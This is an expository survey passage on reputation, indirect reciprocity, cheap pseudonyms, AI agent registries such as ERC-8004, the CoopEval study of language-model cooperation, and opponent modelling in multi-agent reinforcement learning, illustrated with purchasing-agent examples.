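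*Lecture 5* (Pei, 2023) describes a bad equilibrium in a game where both players get 1 if the first plays Top and the second plays Left, and 0 otherwise. There is a small chance that the first player is a type that always plays Top. A second player who cared only about the current round would play Left at once. But in the bad equilibrium, an ordinary first player occasionally plays Bottom, and if the second player chooses Left in such a round, both get nothing from then on. The second player avoids this risk by playing Right during a long waiting period. The first player could end the wait early by playing Bottom, but doesn't because it would then get a smaller reward.

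At δ = 0.99 with fifty rounds of waiting left, only a 1.6% chance of Bottom is enough to keep the second player playing Right. Each round of Top therefore raises the first player's reputation by less than 2% of its previous value. If the reputation starts at 1%, Pei's conditions allow about 170 rounds of waiting, and the first player averages about 0.18 points a round instead of the 1 it could have had.

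Pei also describes a theorem by Chan that extends the failure to most games between equally patient players, including the prisoner's dilemma. One exception is games in which one side's best outcome is the other's worst, as when an established company threatens a newcomer with a price war. Cripps, Dekel and Pesendorfer (2005) proved in *Reputation with equal discounting in repeated games with strictly conflicting interests* that a patient player gets nearly its full commitment payoff in these games.

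The bad equilibrium in Pei's example is fragile. It breaks down if the first player might be a type that chooses among all its moves at random, or if the players can renegotiate out of an arrangement that hurts them both. Evans and Thomas (1997), in *Reputation and Experimentation in Repeated Games with Two Long-Run Players*, found that reputation works again when one player is sufficiently more patient than the other. The players in the 1982 model are equally patient too, but their game has a known last round. Once the counterpart is exposed, mutual defection is the only possible continuation, which rules out the complex rewards and punishments that sustain the wait. Two purchasing agents with an open-ended contract and similar horizons are protected by neither a difference in patience nor a known last round.

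Reputation can also fail with one-time customers if they learn too slowly. In *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (Pei, 2020), each customer sees what every earlier customer chose, but sees the seller's conduct only in the last few sales. The market can start in a phase of distrust, in which a good product gives the seller a small chance of winning over the next customer. A more patient seller will keep trying for a smaller chance, so customers' choices reveal less and learning can become arbitrarily slow. Letting each customer see a few more past sales doesn't rule this out, but inspecting a small fraction of current products does, provided the inspectors certify the good ones and nobody can forge the certificate. Warning customers only about bad products is ineffective.

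### Whether imitation harms the victim

An agent that meets an imitator may do better than one that refuses to trust anyone. In the twelve-month contract above, the agent receives sound parts and earns 3 points in each of the first ten months, whatever the other firm's motives. It then earns 0 in month 11 and 1 in month 12, for a total of 31. Had it defected from the start, it would have earned 16. In an open-ended contract with δ above 0.5, a selfish counterpart that expects permanent retaliation may never gain by cheating, in which case the agent has no practical reason to care that the counterpart cooperates out of self-interest.

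The harm a hostile agent does by imitating a cooperative one depends on when it betrays. Each month of cooperation gains the other agent 2 points over mutual defection, and a betrayal loses it 1 − S, where S is its payoff when cheated. If S = 0, one good month more than makes up for a betrayal. If S = −15, it takes eight good months, or eighty if the betrayal comes in a swap ten times the usual size. An agent that treats a good record as proof of good character is likely to agree to a swap that large.

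Pei (2020), in *Trust and Betrayals*, finds this pattern in a model where every seller is tempted to cheat and sellers differ only in how much good service costs them. In the equilibria Pei constructs, higher-cost sellers sometimes provide good service to rebuild their reputation when it is weaker, but they cheat for certain when buyers are almost convinced that the seller has the lowest cost.

A hostile counterpart that imitates a cooperative one seems harmless while it still has a lot to lose, and the agent should worry more about changes in how much it has to lose than about its motives. A contract nearing its end, a supplier close to bankruptcy, or an unusually large order is a reason for caution even after a year without problems.

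### Starting small and raising the stakes

The agent can try to make a hostile counterpart reveal itself while little is at stake. A research-grant summary on Grantome gives the example of arms treaties, which countries usually negotiate in phases because a large early agreement would be disastrous for the side that kept it if the other cheated. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) studies firms that give a new supplier in a developing country a trial order, though mainly to learn whether the supplier can handle a large project.

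In *Starting Small and Commitment*, two partners unsure of each other's type jointly set the stakes and then decide whether to cooperate or betray. In the best equilibria, they generally start small and raise the stakes over time, and the good and bad types separate quickly. Two good types can cooperate no matter how pessimistic they were about each other at first.

How fast the stakes rise determines when a hostile agent defects. Suppose all payoffs are proportional to the size of the swap, and the purchasing agent stops cooperating for good after one betrayal. The hostile firm is in financial trouble and values each month at only 0.3 of the month before. Counting points above mutual defection again, it gets 4*x* by cheating in a swap of size *x*. If it waits a month and cheats in a swap *g* times larger, it gets

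2*x* + 0.3 × 4*gx*.

Waiting is better only if *g* is above 1/(2 × 0.3), or about 1.67. So the firm behaves well until the swaps reach full size if they double every month, but cheats in the first swap if they grow by only 50% a month.

The table compares three schedules for an agent with δ = 0.9 and S = −15. The last two start at an eighth of full size.

| Schedule | When the hostile firm cheats | Agent's total with a cooperative firm | Agent's total with the hostile firm |
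|---|---|---|---|
| Full size at once | Month 1, full size | 20 | −16 |
| Doubling each month | Month 4, full size | 16.1 | −10.2 |
| Growing by half each month | Month 1, one-eighth size | 14.2 | −2 |

Doubling is never the best of the three. It delays trade with cooperative firms and still exposes the agent to a full-sized betrayal. Growing by half is best if more than about 29% of strangers are hostile, and starting at full size is best below that. Even if 99 in 100 strangers are hostile, the agent can expect a small profit by starting at a thousandth of full size and growing by half. This fits the finding that good types can cooperate however pessimistic they are.

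The method works less well on more patient cheats. A firm that values next month at 0.45 of this one would wait until month 6 of the slower schedule, then cheat in a swap of about 95% of full size. To expose it in the first month, the agent would have to keep growth below about 11% a month and take about twenty months to reach full size. For a firm that values next month at 0.9, no rising schedule works. Agents will rarely know which kind of firm they face. Hua and Watson (2022) model this uncertainty in *Starting Small in Project Choice*, with a continuous range of types whose gain from betrayal is known only to themselves.

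Starting small can also be a mistake when most strangers are trustworthy. In *Building trust*, Kartal, Müller and Tremewan showed in theory and in experiments that gradual trust sometimes leaves the two sides with less in total than a choice between full trust and none.

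## Judging strangers by their public record

An agent that starts small still learns only from its own dealings with a counterpart. In a large market, it may meet a different firm every month and never meet any of them again, so it can't retaliate against a firm that cheats it. But other agents have probably dealt with that firm before. If they share a public record of how firms have treated others, the agent can refuse to cooperate with firms that cheated someone else. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity.

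The reputations in the previous section were beliefs about one long-lived firm. With a public record, every agent judges others and is judged by them, so an agent that punishes a cheater adds a defection to its own record.

### Image scoring and the price of punishing

The biologist Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund proposed a rule called image scoring in 1998. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* explains that an agent's reputation under this rule depends only on whether it cooperated in the past, regardless of its counterpart's reputation. In the simplest version, an agent is labeled good if it cooperated in its last round and bad if it defected. Others cooperate with it only while its label is good.

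Suppose three firms, Ash, Birch and Cedar, trade parts in such a market, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Ash cheated an honest firm last month. Birch, which has a good label, trades with Ash this month and expects Ash to send rejects. Next month Birch will send sound parts to Cedar, which will look up Birch's record before deciding what to send back. The table compares image scoring with an alternative called standing.

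| Birch's move against Ash | Points from Ash | Points from Cedar, image scoring | Two-month total | Points from Cedar, standing | Two-month total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Defect | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Under image scoring, Birch gets a bad label for defecting against Ash, and Cedar then sends Birch rejects. Birch gains 1 point by punishing Ash but loses 3 when Cedar punishes it, so a selfish Birch will cooperate with Ash, and Ash's cheating goes unpunished. If Birch punishes Ash anyway, Cedar gets a bad label in turn for punishing Birch. One accidental batch of rejects can start the same chain of punishments among firms that all meant to cooperate. Later studies found that image scoring can't keep cooperation stable once agents make errors.

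Under the standing rule, an agent loses its good label only if it defects against a counterpart whose label is good. Birch keeps its good label after punishing Ash, so Cedar cooperates and Birch ends up one point ahead. But the rule needs a more detailed record, because Cedar has to know both that Birch defected and that Ash's label was bad at the time.

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa considered every rule for labelling an agent good or bad from three facts: its move, its current label, and its counterpart's label. Those facts can combine in eight ways, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible labelling rules, and each can be paired with any of 16 rules for choosing moves. Only eight combinations, now known as the leading eight, kept cooperation both high and stable when agents made occasional errors. According to *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules* (2023), these combinations reach full cooperation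 as errors become rare.

All of the leading eight rules give an agent a good label for cooperating with a good counterpart and a bad label for defecting against one, and they let a good agent keep its label when it defects against a bad counterpart. They differ only in how they treat the three remaining cases, one of which is a good agent cooperating with a bad one. Under any of them, Ash can recover by cooperating with a good firm, even if that firm sends it defective goods in the meantime. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) has since characterised all the stable rules of this kind, including the leading eight, for markets where everyone sees the same labels.

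### When agents keep private records

The repair depends on firms agreeing about each other's labels, because one mistaken belief can harm two cooperative firms. Suppose Cedar wrongly believes that Ash was in good standing. Birch's defection against Ash then looks unjustified to Cedar, which defects against Birch as punishment. Everyone else sees Cedar defect against a good firm, so Cedar loses its own good label.

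Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, simulated populations in which each member keeps its own list of who is good and sometimes misperceives or misses what others do. Most of the leading eight strategies stopped being stable. In one set of these simulations, detailed in Schmid (2021), *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information*, agents missed 10% of interactions and misperceived 5% of the ones they saw. Agents using Stern Judging, one of the eight, ended up labelling everyone at random, and those using Judging, another of the eight, ended up regarding everyone as bad.

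In further simulations, each of the eight rules competed against unconditional cooperators (ALLC) and unconditional defectors (ALLD), and agents tended to copy whoever earned more. An agent gained five times as much from receiving cooperation as it lost by giving it. ALLD predominated against four of the eight rules. It coexisted with a fifth, Judging, and nobody cooperated. Only one rule, Consistent Standing, predominated in its population. Even where a leading-eight rule survived, cooperation typically stayed below 70%.

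Forgiveness helps tit-for-tat withstand errors, but Schmid found that it doesn't do the same for the leading eight. Those strategies do better when agents judge each other on a finer scale. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* replaces the good or bad label with a running score, and agents treat a counterpart as good if its score is above a threshold. One misperceived move then shifts the score slightly instead of reversing the whole judgment. Agents may also make fewer errors and cooperate more when they share opinions, according to early numerical evidence from Hilbe's team reported in *Scientists develop new and more realistic model of human interaction* (2018).

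AI agents could avoid disagreement by reading one shared database. But a false entry would mislead all of them, so they depend on whoever writes the entries. They also need some assurance that a firm can't escape its record by changing its name.

### Why cheap names make newcomers pay

On the internet, a cheat can often drop its name and return as a newcomer. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) modeled how this affects cooperation. Players meet a random partner each round and can read the whole history of every name. After each round, newcomers replace a fixed share of the players. If names are permanent, players can sustain nearly full cooperation by defecting for one round against anyone who broke the rules in the previous round.

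This punishment fails when players can change names freely, because a cheat can gain 2 points, take a new name, and be treated like any other newcomer. Suppose a tenth of the players leave after each round (δ = 0.9). A cheat then has a 90% chance of still being in the game under its new name. To deter cheating, it must therefore earn at least 2/0.9 ≈ 2.2 points less under that name than it would have under the old one.

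Friedman and Resnick's solution is to treat newcomers worse at first. A newcomer cooperates with an established player, which defects against it with probability *q*. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, an established player averages 3 + 0.1 × 2*q* points a round, because a tenth of its partners are newcomers. A newcomer averages 3 − 0.9 × 3*q* in its first round. The difference is 2.9*q*, which reaches 2.2 when *q* is about 77%. Most newcomers are honest, so nearly all of these defections are deliberate false alarms.

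Punishing newcomers only when someone has just cheated would be better, and it works in a small population that never makes mistakes. But if 1,000 players each slip 1% of the time, only about one round in 23,000 passes without an apparent offence, so newcomers would almost always face punishment.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does appreciably better than dues when the population is large and players make occasional mistakes. Any equilibrium must make established names worth enough more than new ones, on average, to stop players from cheating and returning under a new name. The least wasteful way to create that gap is for established players to defect against cooperative newcomers. Compared with mutual cooperation, the newcomer loses 3 points and the established player gains 2, so the pair loses 1 point in total. If both defected, the pair would lose 4.

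The loss is small if players stay long. With the payoffs in Friedman and Resnick's paper, dues use up about 5% of the gains from cooperation when players stay ten rounds on average, and 14% when they stay four. Dues can also be milder than outright cheating. For example, sellers on early eBay might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before shipping, but ship to established buyers at once.

An entry fee would waste nothing in principle, since it only transfers money. But a fee large enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out poor honest players. Friedman and Resnick prefer a certificate that each person can obtain only once for a given market. An intermediary can use a cryptographic method called a blind signature to check that someone has never had a certificate without learning which name the certificate is for. Players would distrust anyone without one, and honest newcomers could expect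 cooperation from the start. An AI agent is easy to copy, so its certificate would have to belong to the firm that runs it.

### Agents that shed or erase bad records

Feldman and Chuang, in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied agents that always defect and change their name after every round, which is called whitewashing. A tit-for-tat player treats each new name as a stranger and cooperates with it. At δ = 0.9, a whitewasher therefore collects 50 points from tit-for-tat players, who get only 30 from one another. Cooperating with a random subset of strangers doesn't solve the problem. Tit-for-tat can resist whitewashers if each new name carries a penalty of more than about 2.2 points, the same as the dues.

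Feldman and Chuang also let whitewashers compete against agents that use image scores and cooperate with strangers with probability *p*. If half of the image-scoring agents start with good scores, they can win only if *p* is below one half, and even then they don't always win. After the whitewashers have gone, the survivors' average payoff is still proportional to *p*, so at *p* = 0.4 they get only 40% of what they would get from full cooperation. This is partly because image scoring gives an agent a bad score for turning away a stranger.

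A cheat may also keep its name and remove evidence of its cheating. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) models firms that can delete a bad review, for instance by bribing the customer, for less than good service would cost them. Honest firms always provide good service and never delete reviews, while the others do whatever is most profitable. Buyers can't see how many reviews a firm has deleted or how long it has been in business.

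Since every visible review is good, buyers can judge a firm only by how many it has. An opportunistic firm can cheat, delete the review, and keep its current standing cheaply, so it will provide good service only if additional good reviews improve its standing quickly. But honest firms that last a long time tend to have long records, which makes a short record look suspicious and standing improve slowly. Pei proves that when firms last long enough, building a reputation is worth almost nothing to an opportunistic firm, even if very few firms are opportunistic. In every equilibrium, its average payoff is close to what it would get if buyers never trusted it. Showing buyers only part of an honest firm's record helps only when honest firms are already common.

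### Six language models and their partners' records

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested whether language model agents cooperate when they can read their partners' records. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The six models made more than 50,000 decisions in four games:

- a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0;
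- a public goods game, in which three players choose whether to pay into a pot that grows by half and is then split equally;
- the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5 and the cheaper one takes business from the other;
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money and the other decides whether to share the returns.

Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points and did not name the games. In the repeated version, a model kept the same partner, was shown the last three rounds, and was told there was an 80% chance of another round. In the version with records, it met a random partner each round and was shown that partner's last three rounds. A version with deeper records added the histories of the partner's earlier partners and of those partners' own partners. The researchers actually ran 15 rounds each time and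 gave later rounds less weight, to reflect the chance of reaching them.

The table rescales their average payoffs so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| Game | One round only | Same partner | Partners' records | Deeper records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Public goods | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
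| Traveler's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| **Average** | **0.07** | **0.59** | **0.32** | **0.23** |

The results vary widely between games, and each combination of models ran only three times. But in all four games, agents did best with a fixed partner, then with partners' records, then with deeper records. In the traveler's dilemma, they did no better with records than in a single round with no history.

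Tewolde and colleagues prove that deeper records can support full cooperation among selfish players if another round is likely enough. Their proof uses a harsh version of standing, in which an agent that loses its good label never regains it. The models could not have followed that rule exactly, because it requires the whole history and they saw only three rounds. In theory, they could still have sustained full cooperation with a simpler rule, cooperating only while every visible record was spotless.

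Strangely, the models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no history. When the partner had defected, the models defected 80–100% of the time.

Neither difficulty with long histories nor missing context convincingly explains why the models did worse with deeper records. The models coped much better with a fixed partner, where they also had three rounds of history. A model that sees only its partner's moves can't tell justified punishment from cheating, but if that were the problem, deeper records should have helped.

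More plausibly, the models fell into something like image scoring. If a model defects against almost anyone with a recent defection, it puts a defection on its own record, which gives the next partner a reason to defect against it. With random partners, a few frequent defectors can spoil the records of a whole population this way, whereas with a fixed partner the damage stays within the pair. Tewolde and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that a few uncooperative players may "poison the well" for everyone.

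This could also explain part of the strange result about good records. Only first-round partners had no history, and nobody had seen a defection by then. Partners with a cooperative record appeared later, when the models had more reason to expect defection. To separate the effect of the record from the effect of timing, an experimenter could introduce partners without records halfway through a game.

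The same decline might explain why models that had their partners' records scored higher in the prisoner's dilemma when another round was less likely. Their average payoff was 1.54 at δ = 0.7 and 1.32 at δ = 0.9, although a shorter future should make cooperation harder to sustain. The first three rounds make up about two thirds of the score's weight at δ = 0.7 and one third at δ = 0.9. If cooperation fades over time, the average will therefore be higher at δ = 0.7 even if the models behave the same way at both values.

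The models' stated reasons suggest that they also lacked a shared rule for rewarding good conduct. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the explanations that five of the models gave for their moves. In games with records, 58% of explanations mentioned uncertainty about what the other players intended, and none appealed to reciprocity. Tewolde and colleagues didn't test records that come with an explicit rule, such as a good or bad label assigned by the standing criterion. Testing such records would be a useful next experiment because the models would no longer have to work out which defections were justified.

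The models did better when they didn't have to judge a stranger. Average welfare was 0.70 when they could hand their moves to a mediator with a published plan, and 0.80 when they could sign binding contracts to pay each other for particular moves. In the games with a fixed partner, welfare rose from 0.59 to 0.99 when Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to whichever model earned more. They couldn't run the same calculation for the games with public records, so it is unclear whether switching would raise welfare there too. None of the six models is among the strongest of late 2026.

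### Registries for AI agents

Organisations built or proposed several registries for AI agents in 2025 and 2026, but most identify agents without recording how those agents treat others. *AgentHub* (2025) describes the Agent Name Service, a secure directory modelled on the internet's domain name system, and the NANDA Index, which links each agent to signed statements about its capabilities and permissions. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) covers Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, a managed directory that automatically lists agents built with some of the company's tools. A purchasing agent can use registries like these to check that it is dealing with the same firm as last month, but not to look up whether that firm cheats. *TessIndex* (2026) notes that the NANDA Index doesn't fully define how to combine evidence about reputation, and that the Agent Name Service is mainly for naming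 and discovery.

Companies can also run closed registries. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) describes one on Amazon's AgentCore platform where a search returns only agents the operator has published, with their evaluation scores. An operator that controls entry can stop a removed agent from returning under a new name. But evaluation scores mostly help in choosing a capable agent, which may still cheat.

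The main open system with a public record of feedback is Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a proposed standard for agents that deal with strangers from other organisations. It has separate registries for identities, client feedback, and independent checks of an agent's work. Its contracts have been live on Ethereum since January 2026, according to *AgentValve* (2026). A more recent draft, *ERC-8259*, would add a shared list of threats and a trust score that changes with an agent's behaviour.

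So far, the feedback in ERC-8004 is poor evidence of good conduct. *AgentValve* cites measurements by Xiong and colleagues on the Ethereum, BNB Chain and Base blockchains. More than 98% of feedback records included neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task, so a reader can't tell whether the reviewer ever dealt with the agent. Many reviewers also looked like Sybils, meaning false identities under one party's control. When their feedback was removed, 15.8%, 77.9% and 86.8% of rated agents on the three chains had none left.

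Faking a good record is also cheap. The median fee for submitting a review was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on BNB Chain. An agent with ten genuine reviews of 0 out of 100 could raise its average to 90 by adding 90 perfect reviews, which would cost about $5 on Ethereum or 38 cents on BNB Chain. If the agent gains more than that by cheating one victim, it can pay for more fake reviews before it meets the next.

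*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) concludes that the feedback registry provides none of the guarantees a trust signal needs, including that each record reflects a real interaction and that manipulating a score costs more than the manipulator can gain. Under the standard, agents should count only reviewers they have chosen, rather than rely on the simple average. The standard leaves the rating of reviewers to other services, but those don't exist yet. The average also leaves out feedback that reviewers have revoked, so a firm could pay an unhappy customer to withdraw a complaint, much as in Pei's model.

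These measurements may understate honest use. A participant in the forum discussion *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* points out that high fees discourage agents from leaving feedback on Ethereum, that activity on Base is much higher, and that many dealings are not recorded on any blockchain. This might explain why genuine feedback is scarce, but it doesn't make the existing feedback harder to fake.

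*AgentValve* proposes limiting what false identities can gain instead of trying to detect them all. Each agent sets limits on how much trust it extends to others, and these limits form a network. A cheat can create a thousand identities that vouch for each other, but this doesn't increase the total trust that honest agents have agreed to extend to the group. An honest newcomer faces the same limit, so it needs an established agent to risk trusting it first.

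## Opponent modelling in multi-agent reinforcement learning

An agent with no reliable record of a stranger has to judge it by its moves. Many AI agents do this with an opponent model, an internal prediction of the counterpart's actions, type or goals. (Researchers say "opponent" even when the other agent may turn out to be a partner.) Some agents pick the counterpart's type from a list. Others use a neural network that learns its own way of telling counterparts apart. Still others measure how willing a counterpart is to cooperate, or predict how it will learn.

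### Planning against a list of types

Albrecht and colleagues study a general method called Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination, or HBA, which joins Harsanyi's types to the planning equation of the mathematician Richard Bellman. The designer supplies a list of types, each of which gives a probability for every possible move. In each round the agent updates the probability of each type, imagines the ways the next few rounds could go, and picks the move with the highest expected total. If H is the history so far, the value of a move a is

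V(a, H) = Σ P(type | H) × P(m | type, H) × [u(a, m) + γV*(H, a, m)].

The sum runs over the types on the list and the counterpart's possible moves m. Here u is the agent's payoff in this round, γ is its discount factor, and V* is the value of its best move in the next round, after it has seen m and updated its beliefs.

Because the formula includes future beliefs, HBA can calculate when a probe is worth making. Suppose both sides have just defected and the counterpart is either TFT or ALLD. Both types will defect next, so an agent that plans one round ahead defects too. An agent that plans two rounds ahead can cooperate now for 0 points and then defect, which earns 5 if the counterpart is TFT and 1 if it is ALLD. That beats the 2 points from defecting twice if the chance of TFT is above one in four. At this depth, the agent probes only to exploit TFT's reply. It has to plan further ahead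 to find that steady cooperation earns more, and the computation required grows quickly. Each round of the prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes, so ten rounds have about a million possible sequences.

Albrecht and colleagues tested HBA in 78 two-player, two-move games. The agent had a list of ten possible counterpart types, which always included the true one. It often identified the counterpart after three to five rounds, and in most cases in under twenty. Its prior still affected its payoffs long afterwards, because different priors led to different opening moves, which the counterpart reacted to. For instance, if the agent opened by defecting against GRIM, GRIM would defect in every later round.

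The researchers also compared ways of computing a prior automatically. Giving more weight to types against which the agent could earn a lot raised the agent's own payoffs, while giving more weight to types that would themselves earn a lot raised the counterpart's payoffs and the joint total. Neither prior depended on the counterpart's true type, so these gains came from how the agent opened the game.

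### Adding evidence instead of multiplying it

HBA normally multiplies the probabilities that a type gave to each observed move, as Bayes' rule requires for a counterpart with a fixed type. This fails if the type can change. Suppose a firm tosses a coin each month to decide whether its ALLC program or its ALLD program handles the swap. After one sound batch and one bad one, each type has given probability zero to an observed move, so both products are zero and the agent can't normalise them into a posterior.

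The agent can add the probabilities instead of multiplying them. If 60 of 100 batches are sound, ALLC scores 60 and ALLD scores 40, which matches how often the counterpart runs each program. But adding fails when types overlap. If the counterpart is really ALLC and the other candidate is RANDOM, every sound batch adds 1 to ALLC's score and 0.5 to RANDOM's. The agent stays two thirds sure of ALLC, whereas multiplying would have made it almost certain within ten rounds. Albrecht and colleagues prove that adding gives the right answer if the types eventually stop overlapping and stop choosing at random.

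With several counterparts, the agent may also need to track combinations of types. Suppose two suppliers secretly coordinate so that exactly one of them cheats each month. An agent that scores them separately concludes that each cheats half the time, and expects both to cheat in a quarter of months. An agent that scores pairs of types can learn that the two never cheat in the same month, but the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of suppliers.

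### Testing whether any listed type fits

The probabilities only rank the types on the list. They always add up to one, so an agent can be 99% sure of a type that fits badly if the others fit worse. Albrecht and colleagues' agent runs a statistical test during play to detect this. It simulates moves from the favoured type, scores the real and simulated moves for how well they fit that type, and repeats the simulation to estimate how much the scores vary by chance. If the real moves score too differently from the simulated ones, the agent rejects the type.

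In simulated games of 10,000 rounds, the test was close to 100% accurate when behaviours were fixed sequences of random probabilities. One score failed badly on its own because it compared only how often each move occurred, so it could not distinguish a counterpart that alternates between cooperation and defection from RANDOM. Adding a score that checks the predicted probability of each individual move largely solved the problem.

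With counterparts that react to the agent, the test rarely rejected a correct type but often failed to reject a wrong one, because the agent's own moves never led to situations in which the two types would act differently. Accuracy improved considerably when the agent moved at random, though random moves are dangerous against GRIM.

### Counterparts that switch strategy

An opponent may change strategy partway through a repeated interaction, for example when a firm replaces its purchasing software halfway through a contract. Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents*, adapted a method called Bayesian policy reuse to this problem. The agent keeps a library of policies, one for each opponent strategy it knows, and a record of the rewards each policy usually earns against each strategy. After every round, it compares its actual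 reward with these records and updates its belief about which strategy it faces.

Their version, BPR+, keeps the probability of every known strategy above zero. In the earlier test, cooperative firms send sound parts 90% of the time and hostile firms 10%, and an agent with no such limit needed twenty bad batches to undo the evidence of twenty good ones. If the agent never lets the probability of "hostile" fall below 1%, three bad batches in a row are enough to make "hostile" more likely than "cooperative", however long the good record. But a cooperative firm that accidentally sends three bad batches in a row will also look hostile.

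The tests of BPR+ used a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The counterpart started each 100-round game with TFT, Pavlov or ALLD (called Bully in the paper), then switched to another of the three midway through. When it switched from TFT to ALLD, BPR+ detected the switch within three rounds, while an earlier method took more than thirty.

The opposite switch, from ALLD to TFT, was much harder to detect. An agent that is defecting against ALLD sees no change when TFT takes over, because TFT copies its defections. Without deliberate exploration, BPR+ averaged 0.99 points a round, as if the switch had never happened. With exploration that increased when recent rewards were low, it averaged 1.67, while an agent told of every switch immediately could average 2.0. Against most other pairs of strategies, exploration lowered BPR+'s average by at most 0.05 points a round.

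Later methods tried to make detection faster or more general. In *Efficiently detecting switches against non-stationary opponents*, Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues (2017) present DriftER and prove that it detects switches with high probability. *A Deep Bayesian Policy Reuse Approach Against Non-Stationary Agents* uses neural networks and adds a model of the counterpart to the evidence from rewards. *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (2018) extends policy reuse to opponents that use more sophisticated reasoning. Rizvee (2024) points out that BPR+ depends on consistent reward signals, which continuous settings may not provide. The Switching Agent Model instead tracks how badly the assumed policy predicts the counterpart's actions. This could matter a great deal for a purchasing agent, which may not learn what a bad batch cost until months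 later.

### Letting a network find the types

Nobody can list every type in a complex game, so researchers began to train networks that build their own description of the counterpart. He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016), in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave a Q-learning agent a second network that reads the opponent's past behaviour. In one version, several "expert" networks each estimate the value of every move, and the opponent network decides how much weight each expert gets:

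Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + …

This resembles HBA's weighted sum over types. But the designer doesn't specify the types, and the network learns the weights only from its rewards.

They tested it in a simple football game on a grid, against a scripted opponent that played either to attack or to defend. The table gives average rewards, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

| Agent | Against the attacker | Against the defender | Average |
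|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only against the attacker | 0.897 | 0.480 | 0.689 |
| Trained only against the defender | −0.272 | 0.504 | 0.116 |
| Trained against both, no opponent network | 0.811 | 0.498 | 0.655 |
| Trained against both, opponent network added | 0.875 | 0.493 | 0.684 |
| Trained against both, weighted experts | 0.870 | 0.486 | 0.678 |

He et al. emphasise that the opponent networks performed nearly as well as the specialists against both styles. The networks clearly helped an agent that had to train against both. But the agent trained only against the attacker did at least as well on average, without identifying its opponent's style. Its policy happened to work almost as well against a defender as the best policy did, so there was little to gain from knowing which style it faced.

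In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) had the agent use its own policy to model the other player. The agent's network takes in the situation, the agent's goal and a guess at the other player's goal, and outputs a move. To improve the guess, the agent runs the same network from the other player's position and adjusts the guessed goal to make the observed move more probable. It typically makes ten such adjustments after every move.

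In one test, two players each had a secret colour and collected coins on a grid. Both earned more when they collected coins of either player's colour, and lost points for a third colour. Agents that inferred each other's goals by using themselves as a model did better than agents with no model, and better than an adapted version of He and colleagues' network. The approach assumes that the counterpart acts much as the agent would in its place. That assumption was reasonable for two agents trained together on a shared task, but it may make an honest agent slow to recognise a cheat.

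In *Model-Based Opponent Modeling* (Yu et al., 2022), the agent simulated how a counterpart might improve its policy, and how it might improve again after the agent replied. The agent then mixed these simulated policies, giving more weight to those that better matched the counterpart's actual moves. This let it prepare for some counterparts it had never met, provided they were roughly rational.

### Measuring how cooperative a partner is

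Moves in the prisoner's dilemma are labelled as cooperation or defection, but most real interactions have no such labels, and cooperating may take many steps. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, extended tit-for-tat to such games. They trained one policy to maximise the two players' joint reward and another to maximise only the player's own reward. The agent starts with the cooperative policy and estimates how much its partner gains by departing from it. Once these gains pass a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy for long enough to make the departure unprofitable, then returns to cooperation.

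With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a partner that cheats gains 2 points in that round and loses 2 in each round of mutual defection that follows, so two rounds of punishment are enough to deter cheating unless the game is likely to end soon. The agent judges how much the partner gained each time it departed from cooperation, so it can ignore small slips. It doesn't have to decide why the partner cheated or what type of partner it is facing.

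Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, had the agent estimate its partner's degree of cooperation on a scale from 0 to 1. They trained a cooperative policy and a selfish one, and mixed them to make intermediate policies. They then trained a neural network to distinguish the two original policies using sequences of game images. Although the training included only these two extremes, the network's output rose almost linearly with the partner's true degree of cooperation when the partner used a mixture.

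During play, the agent sets its own degree of cooperation slightly above its estimate of the partner's. Two such agents can move from mutual defection to full cooperation. If each adds 0.1 at every step, starting from 0, this takes ten steps. Wang and colleagues tested pairs in two games, one about gathering fruit and one about sharing it, and found that they reached full cooperation even when both agents started with the selfish policy.

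In the usual prisoner's dilemma, this rule loses only 0.1 points a round against a partner that always defects, but a clever partner can exploit it indefinitely. If the partner cooperates 90% of the time, the agent always cooperates. The partner then averages 3.2 points a round and the agent 2.7, and no other cooperation rate earns the partner more.

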